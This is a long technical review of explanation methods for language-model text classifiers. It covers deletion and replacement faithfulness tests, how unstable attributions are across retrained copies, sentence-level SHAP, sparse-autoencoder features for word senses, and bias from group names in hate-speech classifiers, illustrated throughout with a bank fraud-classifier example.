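Under deletion, 18 of the 56 combinations of model, dataset and method did worse than random tokens. Most of the 18 used gradients, which often gave their highest scores to function words at the start of a sentence. The headline result somewhat overstates the problem, since nine of the 18 had win rates between 45% and 50%, close to chance. Basu and Chakraborty also left integrated gradients out of the tests on the larger models because it needed too much memory. Their replacement text is unnatural too. The film review became "gorgeous a seductive an", which is as long as the original but no closer to English than the deleted version. They recommend reporting both the deletion and replacement tests and treating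 any gap between the results as uncertainty, which seems right. Masking did not work as a third option. On GPT-2, which was not trained with masks, it lowered the win rate of attention scores to about 13%, from 60% under deletion.

A comparison with random words is essential. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, examined a gentler test, which blanks out each token with a probability that depends on its score. An attribution method that gives many tokens high scores keeps more of the text, which improves its result. On film reviews, random scores kept 80 words on average, compared with 18 for integrated gradients, and did better on sufficiency (0.132 to 0.089).

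Huang and Chan corrected this by rescaling the scores so that every method keeps the same share of the text. Random scores then came last on sufficiency for both models they tested, as they should. But on comprehensiveness, random scores still beat three of the eight real methods on one model and two on the other. Most methods beat random scores only when at least half the text remained. Huang and Chan can't tell whether the models need that much context to do the task or whether the methods put the top words in the wrong order.

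*The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) reports better results. Its ranking of tokens beat random rankings on 91% of targets when the test removed tokens and on 78% when it put them back. The paper argues that a test must measure the same quantity that the explanation was about. If the bank explains the probability of the label "fraud report", it should test that probability, not whether the model's written answer changes. Whether the scores added up to the right total was a poor guide to how well they did in the tests, with correlations of −0.26 and −0.22. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that methods designed to produce the right total pass that check trivially.

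The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) cites another case in which tests disagree, where the explanations that flipped the label after the fewest deletions could have the worst sufficiency. Group scores need extra care because deleting a group removes more words than deleting a single highlight. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* deals with this by allowing every type of explanation the same number of distinct tokens.

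Even a sound test applies only to the model it was run on. A bank that rents its classifier through an outside company may only be able to examine a similar open model. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) measured how well the deletion scores of different language models agree, and found a median agreement of 0.451 for whole sentences and 0.168 for single words.

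## Two trained copies of one sentiment classifier with different explanations

A classifier's word scores can also change when its design, training data and training procedure stay the same. In *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers* (2021), Zafar, Donini and colleagues trained each classifier twice, from different random starting weights. The two copies gave most texts the same label, but the words scored as most important often differed.

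Each classifier used one of four pretrained encoders (BERT, RoBERTa and a smaller version of each) to turn text into vectors, and new layers on top to choose the label. Both copies of a classifier started from the same encoder, and only the new layers had different starting weights. The classifiers judged the sentiment of financial headlines, single sentences from film reviews (SST-2) and full film reviews (IMDB), or guessed people's professions from short biographies. The two copies gave the same label to 88% to 98% of the test texts, and the researchers compared explanations only for those texts.

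For each text, the researchers took the quarter of tokens with the highest scores in each copy. If $A$ and $B$ are the two sets, their Jaccard overlap is the number of tokens in both sets divided by the number in either:

$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

One SST-2 sentence calls a film "a deftly wrought suspense yarn", and both copies labelled it positive. The top six tokens in the first copy were "substance", "rather", "at", "yarn", "coloring" and "movie". In the second they were "heart", "suspense", "at", "yarn" and the two pieces of "deftly". Two of the ten distinct tokens appear in both lists, an overlap of 20%. The second list looks like a sensible basis for labelling the review positive, whereas the first looks like the result of a fault.

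Most overlaps were higher than this. The middle column below gives the averages over all 16 combinations of dataset and encoder:

| Method | Two trained copies | Trained and "untrained" copy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 68% | 69% |
| SmoothGrad (gradients averaged over noisy inputs) | 67% | 64% |
| Integrated gradients | 56% | 50% |
| SHAP | 65% | 29% |

Jaccard overlap is a strict measure, so two lists of equal length that share 79% of their tokens have an overlap of only 65%. Two random lists would have an overlap of about 14%. On average, the copies therefore agreed on most of the top tokens, though the overlap for integrated gradients ranged from 35% to 82%.

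### The untrained model

The right-hand column comes from a test that Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues devised for image classifiers in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced a model's learned weights with random ones and checked whether its heat maps changed. Some methods produced nearly the same maps as before, and the researchers compared these methods to edge detectors, which trace outlines in a picture without a trained model.

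On text, plain gradients picked out much the same tokens whether the second model was trained or not. SHAP distinguished the two cases far better. But Zafar and colleagues randomised only the layers above the encoder in the "untrained" model. With BERT on SST-2, where the two classes are almost equal in size, this model was right 21% of the time. Swapping its two labels would have made it right 79% of the time, so its predictions still separated positive reviews from negative ones. We should therefore expect some overlap between the tokens picked out for this model and for the trained one.

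The result also depends on how the gradient methods turn a token's several hundred scores, one for each number in its vector, into a single score. Zafar and colleagues used the length of the vector of scores, which is never negative and so doesn't distinguish evidence for a label from evidence against it. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) added up the scores instead. With BERT on SST-2, their integrated-gradients explanations became dissimilar to the originals as soon as they randomised the top layer. They tested only about ten sentences, but the finding suggests that the unsigned scores caused part of the problem. Zafar and colleagues had tried signed scores but dropped them because they did worse in a deletion test. With signed integrated gradients, they had to remove 71% of the tokens to change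 BERT's label on SST-2, compared with 38% with unsigned ones.

They ran the same deletion test on the untrained models. On SST-2, the untrained BERT model's label changed after 26% of the tokens were removed using SHAP scores, compared with 49% using random scores. They count this against the methods, which seems too harsh, because a network with random top layers still computes something from the text, and a good method should find the tokens that affect it. The result does show that a good deletion score is no evidence that the model has learned its task.

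### What low overlap proves

The retraining test relies on implementation invariance, Sundararajan and colleagues' term for the principle that two models should receive the same attributions if they give the same output for every input. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a related assumption behind such tests, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. If that were true, a method that gave different explanations for two models with the same predictions would be unfaithful.

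Two copies of a classifier can give the same labels for different reasons. Suppose two copies of a restaurant classifier both give "The meal was superb and delicious" a positive score of 0.95. The first copy's score falls to 0.60 without "superb" and to 0.93 without "delicious". The second copy's score falls to 0.93 without "superb" and to 0.60 without "delicious". Both copies label all three texts positive, but leave-one-out gives "superb" +0.35 in the first and +0.02 in the second, and each value is correct for its copy. Zafar and colleagues suggest this kind of redundancy as a cause of their results, since a review often contains several words that each support the same label.

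*On Gradient-like Explanation under a Black-box Setting* (2023) notes that methods that use only a model's outputs automatically satisfy implementation invariance. Exact Shapley values can therefore differ between two copies only if the copies respond differently to some version of the text. *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (2021) similarly notes that when a test alters the input, attribution scores may change because the model's reasoning changed.

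A fairer test would check whether explanations differ more when the models' internal workings differ more. *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2020) did this by correlating differences in word scores with differences in activations, the numbers that a network's units produce while processing a text. It compared trained copies and untrained ones. No method was best in every case, although LIME and the gradient methods often did well. Activations averaged over a whole network are a crude measure of its reasoning, but a better one than the label.

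Low overlap proves that a heat map made from one copy may not hold for another. If a bank retrains its fraud classifier every month, a finding that the classifier relies on "unauthorised" may be out of date by the next month, even if accuracy hasn't changed. With SHAP, low overlap may also come from random sampling, which can produce different scores in two runs on the same copy.

### Scoring whole sentences

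In "More Than Words", Zafar and colleagues address both problems by scoring sentences instead of tokens. They object that token highlights lose context and are tiring to read, because they are scattered across a text and often repeat one another. A text also has far fewer sentences than tokens, so SHAP has less to estimate. A ten-sentence review has only 1,024 subsets of sentences, fewer than the 2,068 samples their settings allow.

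The study scored sentences in two ways. The direct method removes whole sentences and runs SHAP on what remains. The indirect method adds up the scores of the tokens in each sentence, and is the only one available for integrated gradients. The texts were IMDB reviews (10 sentences on average), medical abstracts (8) and Wikipedia articles with a promotional or neutral tone (117).

For BERT on IMDB, direct scoring gave two trained copies exactly the same top quarter of sentences in 53% of reviews, but never exactly the same top quarter of tokens. With all four encoders, the median overlap was 5 to 22 points higher for sentences than for tokens on the reviews and abstracts, but 4 to 25 points lower on Wikipedia.

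The comparison with an untrained model is less convincing. The top sentences of the trained and untrained models had no overlap in 49% of reviews, while the top tokens had none in 8%. The researchers take this as a sign of robustness, but much of the difference comes from having fewer sentences than tokens to choose from. Two random choices of two sentences out of ten have no overlap 62% of the time, while two random choices of a quarter of the tokens in a long review almost always overlap. With integrated gradients, sentences did worse than tokens on this test in most cases.

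To measure how much SHAP's explanations vary between runs, the researchers ran it ten times on the same model and text and took the median overlap. When SHAP scored whole sentences directly, the scores were 12 to 67 points more stable than token scores in every combination of dataset and encoder. Most of this gain disappeared when the researchers calculated sentence scores by adding up token scores. On IMDB, these sums were up to five points less stable than the token scores. The improvement comes from giving SHAP fewer things to remove, so software that groups unstable token scores into sentences will not gain the same stability.

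### The human study

The researchers also tested whether the highlights helped people. They randomly assigned crowd workers to see texts with no highlights, highlighted words or highlighted sentences. Each worker read 50 texts and tried to give the true label rather than guess the model's prediction. Highlights covered 10% of a text, so they cut off any sentence longer than that.

| Condition | Reviews: accuracy | Reviews: time per text | Wikipedia: accuracy | Wikipedia: time per text |
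|---|---|---|---|---|
| No highlights | 87% | 42 s | 62% | 46 s |
| Words | 80% | 42 s | 61% | 63 s |
| Sentences | 84% | 42 s | 65% | 41 s |

In both tasks, people were more accurate with highlighted sentences than with highlighted words, and on Wikipedia they were also much faster. On film reviews, however, they did best with no highlights. The researchers suggest that highlights help only when a task is hard.

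The evidence that highlighting sentences works better than highlighting words is weaker than the paper's summary implies by calling the improvement significant. Neither difference in accuracy met the paper's own significance threshold of 0.017, which allows for multiple comparisons (the p-values were 0.03 for reviews and 0.10 for Wikipedia). The number of answers implies only 12 to 15 people in each condition. Reading times varied so much that, for Wikipedia articles with highlighted words, the standard deviation was more than half the mean. Because the workers were looking for the true label, the study measures how useful the highlights were to them, not how faithful the highlights were.

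### What a sentence score leaves out

If the explanation scored the whole sentence "My phone won't hold a charge", the bank's staff would see that "charge" refers to the battery, not a payment. But they could not tell whether "charge" had raised the fraud score and "phone" had lowered it, or whether the classifier had ignored both words.

Changing a prediction also takes more deleted text when whole sentences are removed instead of individual tokens. For BERT on IMDB, the researchers had to remove 15% of the text to change the label when they removed the top tokens, and 61% when they removed the top sentences. Important words were spread throughout the reviews, so nearly every sentence contained some.

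The method explains almost nothing about a one-sentence message, because the single sentence gets the whole total that SHAP would otherwise divide. If the message "Why is there a £12 charge on my statement?" has a fraud score of 0.35 and an empty message has 0.10, the sentence gets +0.25. This doesn't tell staff who already have the 0.35 why the message got that score. Headlines and SST-2 sentences have the same problem, and "More Than Words" tested neither. Scoring phrases instead would be a natural compromise, and the researchers planned to try it.

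### Two hundred copies and the missing "John"

Two copies are a small sample. In *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models*, Bogaert, de Marneffe and colleagues (2024) trained 200 copies of CamemBERT, a French model based on RoBERTa, to separate news articles from opinion pieces. Accuracy ranged from 93.1% to 96.6%, and the researchers could select 100 copies with no statistically significant differences in accuracy. They explained the predictions with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output back through the network and divides it among the tokens.

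On two short news texts, the correlations between the copies' explanations were about 0.15 and 0.39, where identical explanations would give 1 and random ones 0. Restricting the comparison to the most accurate copies made little difference. Three copies labelled one article correctly, but two of them gave high scores mainly to punctuation, conjunctions and quotation marks, while the third gave high scores to "parties", "government" and "European Union". Bogaert and colleagues argue that picking one explanation for a person on trial would be partly arbitrary, and that researchers should report the distribution over many copies. A simpler model, built on 19 linguistic features, gave the same explanation after every training run, but its accuracy was only 88.9%.

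Training took about eight minutes per copy, so a bank with a classifier of this size could train a few dozen. *Finding Words Associated with DIF* (2025), which uses SHAP to look for words that make exam questions unfair to some groups, took the smaller precaution of training each model a second time. Extra copies show how much an explanation depends on chance in training, but they cannot explain a decision by the copy the bank used, because that copy may have reached its label in an unusual way.

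Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, investigated when explanations are stable. They again trained 200 copies for each task, kept 100 of similar accuracy, and correlated each copy's LRP scores with the average of the others. In their simplest task, every sentence had ten words, and the two classes differed only in whether the sentence contained "John" or "James". All the copies reached 100% accuracy, and their explanations were almost identical, with nearly all the relevance on the name. Shuffling the words of each sentence made the explanations slightly less stable.

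The researchers then replaced "James" with a random word, such as "today". The classifier could still be right every time, but it now had to recognise the second class by the absence of "John", so no word in those sentences was evidence for the label. Stability for that class fell to about 0.7. This figure overstates how well two copies agree, because a copy correlates better with an average than with another single copy; 0.7 corresponds to roughly 0.5 between two copies. The highest average scores tended to go to words at the beginning and end of the sentence and next to the replaced word. Explanations from different copies can therefore partly agree on irrelevant words, so stability does not prove that an explanation is informative.

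The type of task mattered even more than the class. Loncour and colleagues compared the French news task with sorting scientific abstracts into astrophysics and mathematics. They attribute the large gap in stability to the abstracts' more distinctive vocabulary, but acknowledge that text length and language may also have contributed. Their models were the base versions of RoBERTa and CamemBERT, so the results don't measure how much explanations vary between copies of today's much larger models.

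The bank's "other" label is largely a class of this kind, since it groups messages that don't report fraud. LRP makes the relevance scores at each layer add up to 1, so it assigns relevance to some words even when none of them support the label. SHAP has an advantage here because its scores can add up to nearly zero. If the classifier gives an empty message a 0.90 probability of being "other" and "Please send me a new PIN" 0.93, the SHAP scores for the words add up to only 0.03. A heat map that scales its colours to the highest score could still show "PIN" in bright red, so the bank should display the total next to the colours.

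## Separating the senses of a word inside a language model

A heat map gives "charge" one score, whichever sense the word had in the message. *SensePOLAR* (2023) proposes explaining a classifier's decision by word senses instead. It describes the vector that a model such as BERT has computed for a word in its sentence by the vector's position on a set of scales, each running between two opposite senses. For the bank, one scale might run from "charge" as a fee to "refund", and another from "charge" as filling a battery to "drain". Somebody has to supply the pairs of opposites, with example sentences for each. The paper illustrates the method by finding the scales that discriminate best for a sentiment classifier on SST-2, the film-review sentences.

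From an explanation like this, the bank's staff could learn that a message scored highly because it mentioned a payment. But the paper does not quantitatively compare its method with other explanation methods, and its scales cover only the senses somebody thought to list. The alternative is to look for the senses in the model's own vectors.

### Ambiguous words and ambiguous neurons

A polysemous word, such as "charge", has several meanings regardless of which model reads it. A neuron, or a direction in a model's vectors, is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) distinguish the two terms in *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, since neither property implies the other. For example, a neuron that responds to "charge" in every sense may only be recognising the spelling, in which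 case it has one function and is not polysemantic. One that responds to both "giraffe" and "Tuesday" is polysemantic, although neither word is ambiguous.

The usual explanation for polysemantic units is that a model has to represent more properties than its vectors have numbers. A vector of 768 numbers has room for only 768 directions at right angles to one another. Svozil (2026), in *Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy*, points out that far more directions fit if they may overlap slightly. Two random directions in $d$ dimensions typically overlap by about $1/\sqrt{d}$, which is 0.036 for 768 dimensions. The disadvantage is that the properties interfere with one another. If a vector $h=au+bv$ contains a payment property $u$ with strength $a$ and a battery property $v$ with strength $b$, then measuring the payment property gives

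$$u^\top h=a+b\,(u^\top v)$$

The second term is an error caused by the battery property. The error is small for one pair of properties, but errors can add up when many properties are active. Svozil notes that this geometric fact does not prove that a trained model uses all the available directions.

A word's senses are also mixed together in its stored vector, the one that the model looks up before it reads the context. In 2018 Arora and colleagues described a model of language in which this vector is roughly an average of separate sense vectors, weighted by how often each sense occurs in the training text. If 70% of the uses of "charge" concerned payments, 20% batteries and 10% accusations, then, in the form Svozil gives,

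$$v_{\text{charge}}\approx 0.7\,v_{\text{payment}}+0.2\,v_{\text{battery}}+0.1\,v_{\text{accusation}}$$

The average describes the word across the whole training text, as the mean score for "sick" did across 100 reviews, so it cannot identify the sense in one message. Arora's result concerns older systems such as word2vec, which give a word the same vector in every sentence. *xSense* (2018) tried to separate the senses in such vectors. It converted each vector into a longer one, picked out the entry that represented the word's sense in a given sentence, and wrote a definition of that sense.

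A transformer starts with the same stored vector for every occurrence of "charge", then uses context to compute a separate vector for each one. These vectors can also differ for reasons other than sense, and a person can't tell which sense a vector represents by looking at its 768 numbers.

### How a sparse autoencoder splits a vector

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite another model's vectors as sums of a few features. It first turns a vector $x$ into a much longer list of numbers $f(x)$, and then rebuilds the vector from that list:

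$$f(x)=\sigma\bigl(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b_{\text{dec}})+b_{\text{enc}}\bigr),\qquad \hat{x}=W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x)+b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each number in $f(x)$ is the activation of one feature, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is that feature's direction. The function $\sigma$ is usually ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the matrices $W$ and the offsets $b$ to minimise

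$$\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2+\lambda\,\|f(x)\|_1$$

The first term is the error in the rebuilt vector. The second adds up the activations, so it pushes most of them to zero, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly it does so.

For "My phone won't hold a charge", the autoencoder might rewrite the vector at "charge" as 3.1 times a "batteries" feature plus 1.4 times a "the word *charge*" feature. For a message about a fee, it might use 2.8 times a "bank fees" feature plus 1.4 times the same word feature. Staff could then read the sense directly from the features. The training formula has no term for meaning, so researchers work out what a feature represents afterwards, usually by reading the texts that activate it most strongly. Some features have no clear interpretation.

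Two popular variants change $\sigma$. TopK keeps only the $k$ largest activations, and JumpReLU sets every activation below a threshold to zero. Both were designed for more accurate reconstruction from fewer active features, which may not separate senses better.

### A test on 1,112 pairs of sentences

Minegishi and colleagues built a test called PS-Eval to measure this separation directly. They took pairs of sentences from Word-in-Context, a dataset in which both sentences contain the same word and a label states whether its meaning is the same. They kept only words that are a single token in GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model from 2019. This left 556 pairs with the same meaning and 556 with different meanings. For example, a sentence about astronauts walking in outer "space" and one about the "space" between a man's teeth are labeled as different, while the teeth sentence and one about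 an open "space" in the jungle are labeled as the same.

For each sentence, the researchers ran the autoencoder on the vector at the target word and noted which feature had the highest activation. Each pair then falls into one of four cells:

| | Same meaning | Different meanings |
|---|---|---|
| Same strongest feature | True positive | False positive |
| Different strongest features | False negative | True negative |

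Recall is the share of same-meaning pairs that get the same feature. Precision is the share of pairs with the same feature that have the same meaning, and the F1 score combines the two. Specificity is the share of different-meaning pairs that get different features.

A publicly available autoencoder for GPT-2 small had a recall of 94% but a specificity of only 38%, meaning that for 62% of the pairs with different meanings, the strongest feature was the same in both sentences. Its accuracy was 66%, where guessing would give 50%. Public autoencoders for Pythia 70M and the larger Gemma 2 2B had accuracies of 51% and 52%.

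The researchers also trained their own autoencoders on GPT-2 small to compare activation functions. For JumpReLU, the table gives the threshold at the start of training, since this version adjusts it:

| Activation function | F1, layer 4 | F1, layer 6 |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.762 | 0.751 |
| JumpReLU, 0.001 | 0.667 | 0.620 |
| JumpReLU, 0.0001 | 0.659 | 0.614 |
| TopK, 384 features | 0.655 | 0.599 |
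| TopK, 192 features | 0.617 | 0.632 |
| TopK, 96 features | 0.649 | 0.620 |

Minegishi and colleagues rank ReLU first, then JumpReLU, then TopK. ReLU does have the best numbers in both layers, although a caption in the paper's appendix incorrectly lists JumpReLU as the best. The order of the other two is less certain, because TopK has the best result after ReLU in layer 6.

An autoencoder that gave every word the same strongest feature could not distinguish senses, but it would still have a recall of 1, a precision of 0.5 and an F1 score of 0.667. None of the alternatives to ReLU scores higher. The best of them, JumpReLU in layer 4, has a recall of 0.995 and a precision of 0.500, so it hardly distinguishes senses by this measure. For this model, these results are good evidence for the paper's broader conclusion that better reconstruction and sparsity do not guarantee better separation of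 meanings.

Making the autoencoder wider generally improved accuracy. In layer 4, accuracy rose from 60.1% with eight times as many features as the original vector has numbers to 66.7% with 64 times as many, then fell slightly at 128 times. In layer 6, accuracy started at chance and was still rising at the largest size, where it reached 66.9%.

### Why random features look good

The researchers also report that specificity increases from about the sixth layer onwards, even though the autoencoders reconstruct deeper layers less accurately. They conclude that the model separates meanings gradually across its layers. Within a single layer, the attention output had much higher specificity than the other components, which they take as evidence that attention helps separate senses.

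But a high specificity is easy to get. Suppose an autoencoder with 24,576 features, the researchers' standard size, chose its strongest feature at random each time. On average, two sentences would get the same feature once in 24,576 pairs, so the specificity would be 99.996%. Recall would be 0.004%, because sentences with the same meaning would almost never match either, and accuracy would be 50%. (The paper calculates a much smaller chance of a match, apparently by counting pairs of features, but its conclusion is the same.) The researchers therefore advise against using specificity alone.

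The paper's claims about depth and attention rely heavily on specificity. The attention output had a lower F1 score than the other components, so some of its high specificity may come from features that vary between sentences for reasons unrelated to meaning. Accuracy at the standard width was also lower in layer 6 (63.7%) than in layer 4 (65.9%). Context probably separates senses as a text passes through the layers, but these figures are weak evidence for that.

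Looking only at the strongest feature can cause the opposite problem, missing a separation that exists. If "the word *charge*" were the strongest feature in both of the bank's messages, PS-Eval would count a failure, even if a "batteries" feature and a "bank fees" feature ranked just below it. The researchers' standard ReLU autoencoder had about 531 active features at a time, and the test uses only one of them.

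The strongest feature may track a word's spelling rather than its meaning. The researchers interpreted features with the logit lens, which converts a direction inside the model into scores for the next token. For "space", the feature from the astronaut sentence gave high scores to "flight" and "gravity", and the one from the teeth sentence gave high scores to "Layout" and "vacated", though "shuttle" was in both lists. For "ball" in the sense of a dance, the top token was "oons" and the third was "oon". These look like the endings of "balloons" and "balloon", so this feature probably tracks spelling.

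Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge the limitation and suggest comparing all the features in future. They made one such comparison and found that the full lists of features for different-meaning pairs were further apart than GPT-2's original vectors. But it included only different-meaning pairs, so it does not show whether same-meaning pairs stayed close together.

### The senses of "bug"

A language model also has a table of output vectors, with one row for each token. In its last step, it compares its final internal vector with every row to score each possible next token. "Bug" has a single row, which the model uses whether the word means an insect, a software fault or a hidden microphone. *Sparse Readout Prism* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) splits these rows into features, whereas PS-Eval studied the vectors that a model computes from a text.

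They train a sparse autoencoder on the rows of the table, so that the row for token $v$ becomes $w_v=\mu+\sum_i z_{v,i}d_i+r_v$. Here $\mu$ is the average row, $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $z_{v,i}$ is how much of that feature the row contains, and $r_v$ is whatever the features fail to capture. For a final vector $h$, the difference between the scores of tokens $A$ and $B$ is then

$$h^\top(w_A-w_B)=\sum_i(z_{A,i}-z_{B,i})\,h^\top d_i+h^\top(r_A-r_B)$$

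The amounts $z$ never change. The context affects only $h$, and so determines how much each feature contributes.

After "The programmer reproduced the crash and filed a", the model Qwen3.5-2B scores "bug" 20.37 above "insect". The features account for 20.43 of this difference and the remainder for −0.06, with the largest contributions coming from features for software defects. After "The child watched a tiny crawling", the model scores "bug" 7.7 above "error", and insect features support "bug". The fit is worse here, as the features account for only 6.2 of the difference. The senses of other words separate less cleanly. For example, the features for "pipe" mix plumbing with the Unix command of the same name.

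The researchers then tested whether features could identify senses in new sentences. They used CoarseWSD-20, a dataset of sentences that each contain one of 20 ambiguous words, labelled with its sense. For each sense, they chose the eight features whose average contribution in the training sentences differed most from their contribution for the other senses. They assigned a new sentence to the sense whose eight features contributed most in total. The table gives balanced accuracy, which counts rare senses as much as common ones:

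| | Qwen3.5-2B | Qwen3.5-9B | R1-Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words tested | 20 | 20 | 13 |
| Eight features per sense | 89.9% | 92.3% | 79.8% |
| Eight features, shuffled training labels | 40.8% | 40.7% | 42.2% |
| All features | 94.7% | 97.0% | 89.2% |
| Full internal vector | 95.8% | 97.1% | 92.0% |

The result with shuffled labels shows that not just any eight features would do. The last row is a simple baseline, which assigns a sentence to the sense with the nearest average vector and needs no autoencoder. It beats the eight features on every model, including by 12 points on R1-Llama-8B. Using the vector directly is therefore better for anyone who only wants to know the sense of a word. The features are useful because a person can inspect them, although this has limits. One author checked 99 labelled features in the paper's figures and judged 66 to be both relevant to the example and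 pushing the score in the expected direction. Many of the rest concerned capital letters, spaces or word fragments.

The features also vary between training runs of the autoencoder, even when the language model stays the same. When He and colleagues trained three autoencoders on the same Qwen table, the main tokens of a typical feature had a Jaccard overlap of only 0.32 to 0.42 with those of its best match in another run. Combining up to three features from the other run recovered 83% to 90% of those tokens, so the second run had mostly divided the same material differently.

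### What neither study explains

PS-Eval records whether features change with a word's meaning, but doesn't trace them to a classifier's label. Sparse Readout Prism explains the score of a token that the model might write next, not a classifier's decision. In the sense test, the researchers placed the ambiguous word at the end of a prompt and scored it there, although R1-Llama-8B typically ranked more than a thousand other tokens above it.

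If the bank asked a GPT-type model to label a customer's message "fraud" or "other", Sparse Readout Prism could divide the difference between the two answers' scores among the model's features. It might show that features for crime and deception supported "fraud". That would explain the sense of "fraud" in the model's answer, but staff would still not know which sense the model had given to "charge" in the input message.

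### Sparse features in text classifiers

Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026), in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, apply the technique to a text classifier. They use their tool, SAEfarer, to examine a BERT model that sorts news articles into four categories: world, sports, business, and science or technology. The autoencoder represents each token's 768 numbers using 6,144 features, of which only eight can be active at once.

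The model has 6,144 features, too many to read through, so the tool ranks them by the classifier's results. For each feature, it collects the articles that activate it and counts their true and predicted labels. A user can then ask which features have the highest share of technology articles that the classifier mistook for business. The bank could similarly look for features common among false fraud alarms. If one of them activated on text about phone batteries, staff would have good reason to investigate how the classifier handles "charge".

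One feature in the paper shows that this separates word senses only partly. Its highest activations are all on mentions of the Space Shuttle, but it also activates more weakly on "shuttled" in an article unrelated to space, and on "Enterprise" in "like something from the USS Enterprise". The researchers identify this as the aircraft carrier, not the space shuttle of that name, though the short extract shown could equally refer to the starship from Star Trek. The feature's meaning is clear at its strongest activations and vague at weaker ones, which the researchers say is common. The ranking nevertheless counts articles equally whether the activation is weak or strong.

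Five PhD students tried the tool and generally liked it, but they ran into the same lack of context. When a user copied an extract into the test box, the feature could respond differently, because words outside the extract had affected the original activation. Some participants doubted the quality of the autoencoder. The study did not compare SAEfarer with a simpler tool, such as a ranked list of words. Kerrigan and colleagues warn that their rankings show only correlation. For example, a feature for Saturdays could appear mostly in sports articles without affecting the sports label.

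Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification*, do test whether features affect the model's label. Their method, ClassifSAE, trains an autoencoder together with a small classifier that must reproduce the language model's labels from a limited set of features. This concentrates in that set the features that matter for the task. A further penalty discourages any feature from being active in more than a tenth of the texts. To measure a feature's influence, they set it to zero, rebuild the vector, and check whether the model's label changes. They average the result over only the texts in which the feature was active, since a rare feature can matter a great deal when it appears.

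They compared five methods on seven language models and four datasets, with 20 features per method. The table shows the smallest and largest models. "Coherence" is based on how similar the texts that activate the same feature are, according to a separate model that compares sentences:

| Method | BERT: labels changed | BERT: coherence | Llama 8B: labels changed | Llama 8B: coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
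| Independent component analysis | 2.5% | 0.01 | 3.7% | 0.04 |
| ConceptSHAP | 6.6% | 0.25 | 2.4% | 0.39 |
| HI-Concept | 29.7% | 0.18 | 7.3% | 0.10 |
| Plain TopK autoencoder | 2.0% | 0.31 | 16.0% | 0.07 |
| ClassifSAE | 9.9% | 0.45 | 17.6% | 0.37 |

Independent component analysis, a statistical technique from 1994, is the simplest of the five. It reconstructs BERT's vectors well enough to preserve 99.5% of the labels, but its components are active in every text and individually have little effect. HI-Concept, which trains its features to affect the label, changes far more of BERT's labels than ClassifSAE does, but its features are less coherent. ClassifSAE has the best coherence on most models, though ConceptSHAP is slightly ahead on Llama. The researchers describe the pattern as a trade-off between influence and interpretability.

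These results are good evidence that an autoencoder works better when it is trained for the task. They do not show that sparse features are better than the simplest explanations, because the main comparison leaves out linear classifiers trained on the same vectors or on word counts. Setting a feature to zero also has the same weakness as removing a word from a sentence, because the rebuilt vector may be unlike anything the model has processed.

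A more basic limitation for ambiguous words is that Le Bail and colleagues examine only one vector per text, the one from which the model predicts the label. The features they find in it are topics such as technology companies or cybersecurity. In the bank's classifier, a "card fraud" feature could summarise a whole message without showing which sense the model had assigned to "charge".

The bank could combine the two approaches by training an autoencoder on its classifier's vectors for individual tokens, as Kerrigan and colleagues did, and then removing features, as Le Bail and colleagues did. It would need a few hundred messages in which staff had labelled the sense of "charge". If a payment feature were active in the messages about payments and inactive in those about batteries, the bank could set it to zero only at "charge" and measure how far the fraud score fell. Removing random features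 of similar strength would show how much of the fall came from disturbing the vector. The bank should also try a method that needs much less computation. It would subtract the average "charge" vector in the battery messages from the average in the payment messages and remove that direction instead. If this predicts the fraud score just as well, the bank doesn't need the autoencoder.

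## Group names in hate-speech classifiers

Hate-speech classifiers have often flagged harmless sentences just because they mention a group of people. Unlike "charge", words such as "Muslim" and "gay" mean much the same in an insult as in a news report, but the rest of the sentence uses them differently.

Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, describe a classifier that gave "I am a gay man" a high score for toxicity. They had trained it on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. "Gay" occurred in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. In their test sample, 9.6% of comments were toxic, and if the training data had the same share, then

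$$P(\text{toxic}\mid\text{gay})=\frac{0.03\times 0.096}{0.005}\approx 0.58$$

A classifier that flagged every comment containing "gay" would therefore have been right more than half the time. Flagging every comment containing "muslim" would have been right 19% of the time, and for "black" the figure was 11%, barely above average. The imbalance was much worse for some names than others.

The way researchers collect posts makes this worse. Hate speech is rare, so they look for it where it is more common. One widely used set of 24,783 tweets started with a search for 1,000 terms from HateBase, an online list of hate-speech terms, and only 17% of the tweets were labeled neither hateful nor offensive. Other researchers take posts from websites with a lot of hate speech, where friendly or neutral mentions of Muslims and Jews are presumably scarcer than in ordinary writing. *Nuanced Metrics for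 Measuring Unintended Bias* (2019) gives labelers' prejudices as another possible cause.

Dixon's team repaired their classifier by adding 4,620 harmless Wikipedia passages containing the over-represented names to its training data. They tested it on template sentences, such as "I am a ___ person, ask me anything", and measured the AUC, the chance that a random toxic sentence scores higher than a random harmless one. The AUC rose from 0.952 to 0.960, while adding random Wikipedia passages instead lowered it to 0.946. The repair takes little work, but someone has to know which names need more examples.

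### Sampling and occlusion

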